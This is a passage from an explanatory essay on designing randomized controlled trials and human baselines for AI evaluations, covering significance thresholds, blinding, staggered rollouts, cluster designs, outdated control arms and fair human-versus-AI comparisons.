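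The stricter level would disqualify several widely cited or promising results. The ChatMind trial's main result had a p-value of 0.046. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down had a p-value of about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval. The control arm's advantage in naming medical conditions would still qualify, since its p-value was below 0.001 against each of the three models.

Researchers then need more participants or will miss more real effects. In the example with pass rates of 60% and 52%, the number of people per arm rises from 600 to about 1,020. If the researchers recruit only 600, their chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to 50%. That may be acceptable when a company wants to advertise a benefit, but it is a bad choice when the effect is a harm, because missing a real danger can be much worse than investigating a false alarm.

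A strict threshold is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own advice to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, and it doesn't correct for a badly chosen control arm. A large enough study with no control arm would find a tiny p-value even if participants had simply improved on their own. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better. It seems more useful to report the interval and let readers compare it with a pass mark that fits the decision.

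### Participants who know which arm they are in

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that hiding the AI from participants is often impossible, because talking to it is the task. People without it may then react to missing out, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two opposite reactions. Some people in the control group become discouraged and try less hard, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. Others work harder to prove they can manage without it, which hides a benefit. Comparing results can't show which reaction was stronger, but records of how long people worked may help.

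An objective outcome, such as a timed task or a laboratory measurement, removes the bias in self-reports but not differences in effort. It may also measure the wrong thing, as when programmers finish sooner but write code that others can't maintain.

When people grade the results, the graders at least can be kept unaware of who used AI. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the work, using graders who have no other role in the study, and checking that graders agree with one another. Blinding protects against graders who favour or distrust AI, but not against the effects of participants' expectations. Graders may also recognise AI-written text by its style. Asking them to guess which arm each piece came from would show how well the blinding worked.

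The people who analyse the data can be blinded too. The FDA guidance says that knowing who received the treatment can influence which results researchers exclude, how hard they try to get missing answers, and which statistical test they choose. Labelling the arms A and B until the analysis is finished takes almost no effort.

Researchers can also give the control arm the same software with the AI features switched off. This separates the effect of the AI from the effect of a convenient layout, but it isn't a sham AI, because participants can see that the AI is missing.

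### When nobody will go without

Some participants need treatment, and others, like many of METR's developers, refuse to work without AI. One solution is to give everyone the tool, but at different times. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this an underused opportunity, since companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once anyway.

Suppose that a firm draws lots and gives an assistant to half its teams in January and to the other half in April. By the end of March, the share of tasks finished on time has risen from 50% to 58% in the early teams and from 48% to 53% in the late ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

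(58 − 50) − (53 − 48) = 3 percentage points

Teams that get the assistant later show how much would have changed without it. But if managers choose the order, the calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed equally without the assistant, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic or most overworked teams go first.

Even with a random order, the late teams know they are waiting, so the design shares the weaknesses of a waitlist. Early users may pass on tips or AI-written templates to colleagues who don't have the tool yet. Once everyone has the tool in April, no control arm remains, so the study can't measure effects that take a year to appear.

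Assigning whole teams reduces sharing between the arms, but it requires more people, because members of a team tend to have similar results. The required number is multiplied by:

1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

With teams of 10 and a within-team correlation of 0.1, a trial that needed 600 people per arm needs 1.9 times as many, or about 1,140.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also suggests offering the control arm access to the AI after the study. This is fair to participants, but if researchers promise access at the start, the untreated arm becomes a waitlist. If the ethics board agrees, they could avoid this by making the offer only after the final measurement.

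### A control arm that goes out of date

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen control arms that used basic internet search, other software or access to human experts. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so the benefit of an assistant is always relative to some earlier tool. The practitioners wanted studies to specify which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and some suggested standard sets of control tools for common settings.

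Giving control groups a standard set of tools makes studies comparable, but the tools people ordinarily use keep improving. If control groups always use current tools, comparisons with them can miss a large total change, as in the biology trials. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with enough participants can include two control arms, one with a fixed set of older tools and one with whatever people use now. Comparison with the first arm measures the accumulated change, and comparison with the second measures what the new model adds today.

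People's skill with AI also changes. Another practitioner complained that studies confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A trial of beginners can measure current skill, but a company deciding whether to release a model may need to estimate future skill. Training some participants beforehand would give a rough idea of the difference.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how AI companies choose controls.

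### Matching a human baseline

A claim that an AI performs as well as a person needs a comparison in which both do the same task under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving both the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. It also recommends recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits claims about people in general, but a claim about replacing doctors needs a sample of doctors. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises researchers for often using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators, and calling the result "human-level".

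*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build other AI agents, shows how hard matching is. For each task, two people who had not written it had about four hours to attempt it. They could question the same simulated customer as the AI, and their work was scored the same way. But they could also use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the model they were competing against. The baseline therefore represents a person working with AI, and can't show how the AI compares with an unaided person.

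The AI and human scores are also calculated differently. The AI's score is the average of three successful attempts, which favours the AI because it leaves out any that failed. On most tasks, this average was below the score of the better of the two people. That comparison favours humans, because the better of two people is typically about half a standard deviation above the average person. *AppSci-Bench* found that neither side was consistently ahead.

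McCaslin and colleagues would require developers to justify summarizing people's results differently from the AI's. They also ask for the number of people in the baseline and the resources those people could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked reports from three leading developers against their standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.
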